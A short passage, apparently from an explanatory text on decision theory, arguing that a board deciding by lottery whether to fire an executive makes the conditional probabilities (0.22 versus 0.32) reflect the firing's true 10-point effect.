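Choosing at random solves both problems if the board adjusts the payoffs as described above. If a lottery decides whether the executive is fired, the decision gives no information about the company, and the correct conditional probabilities are 0.22 after a firing and 0.32 otherwise. The difference of 10 percentage points is the true effect of the firing.
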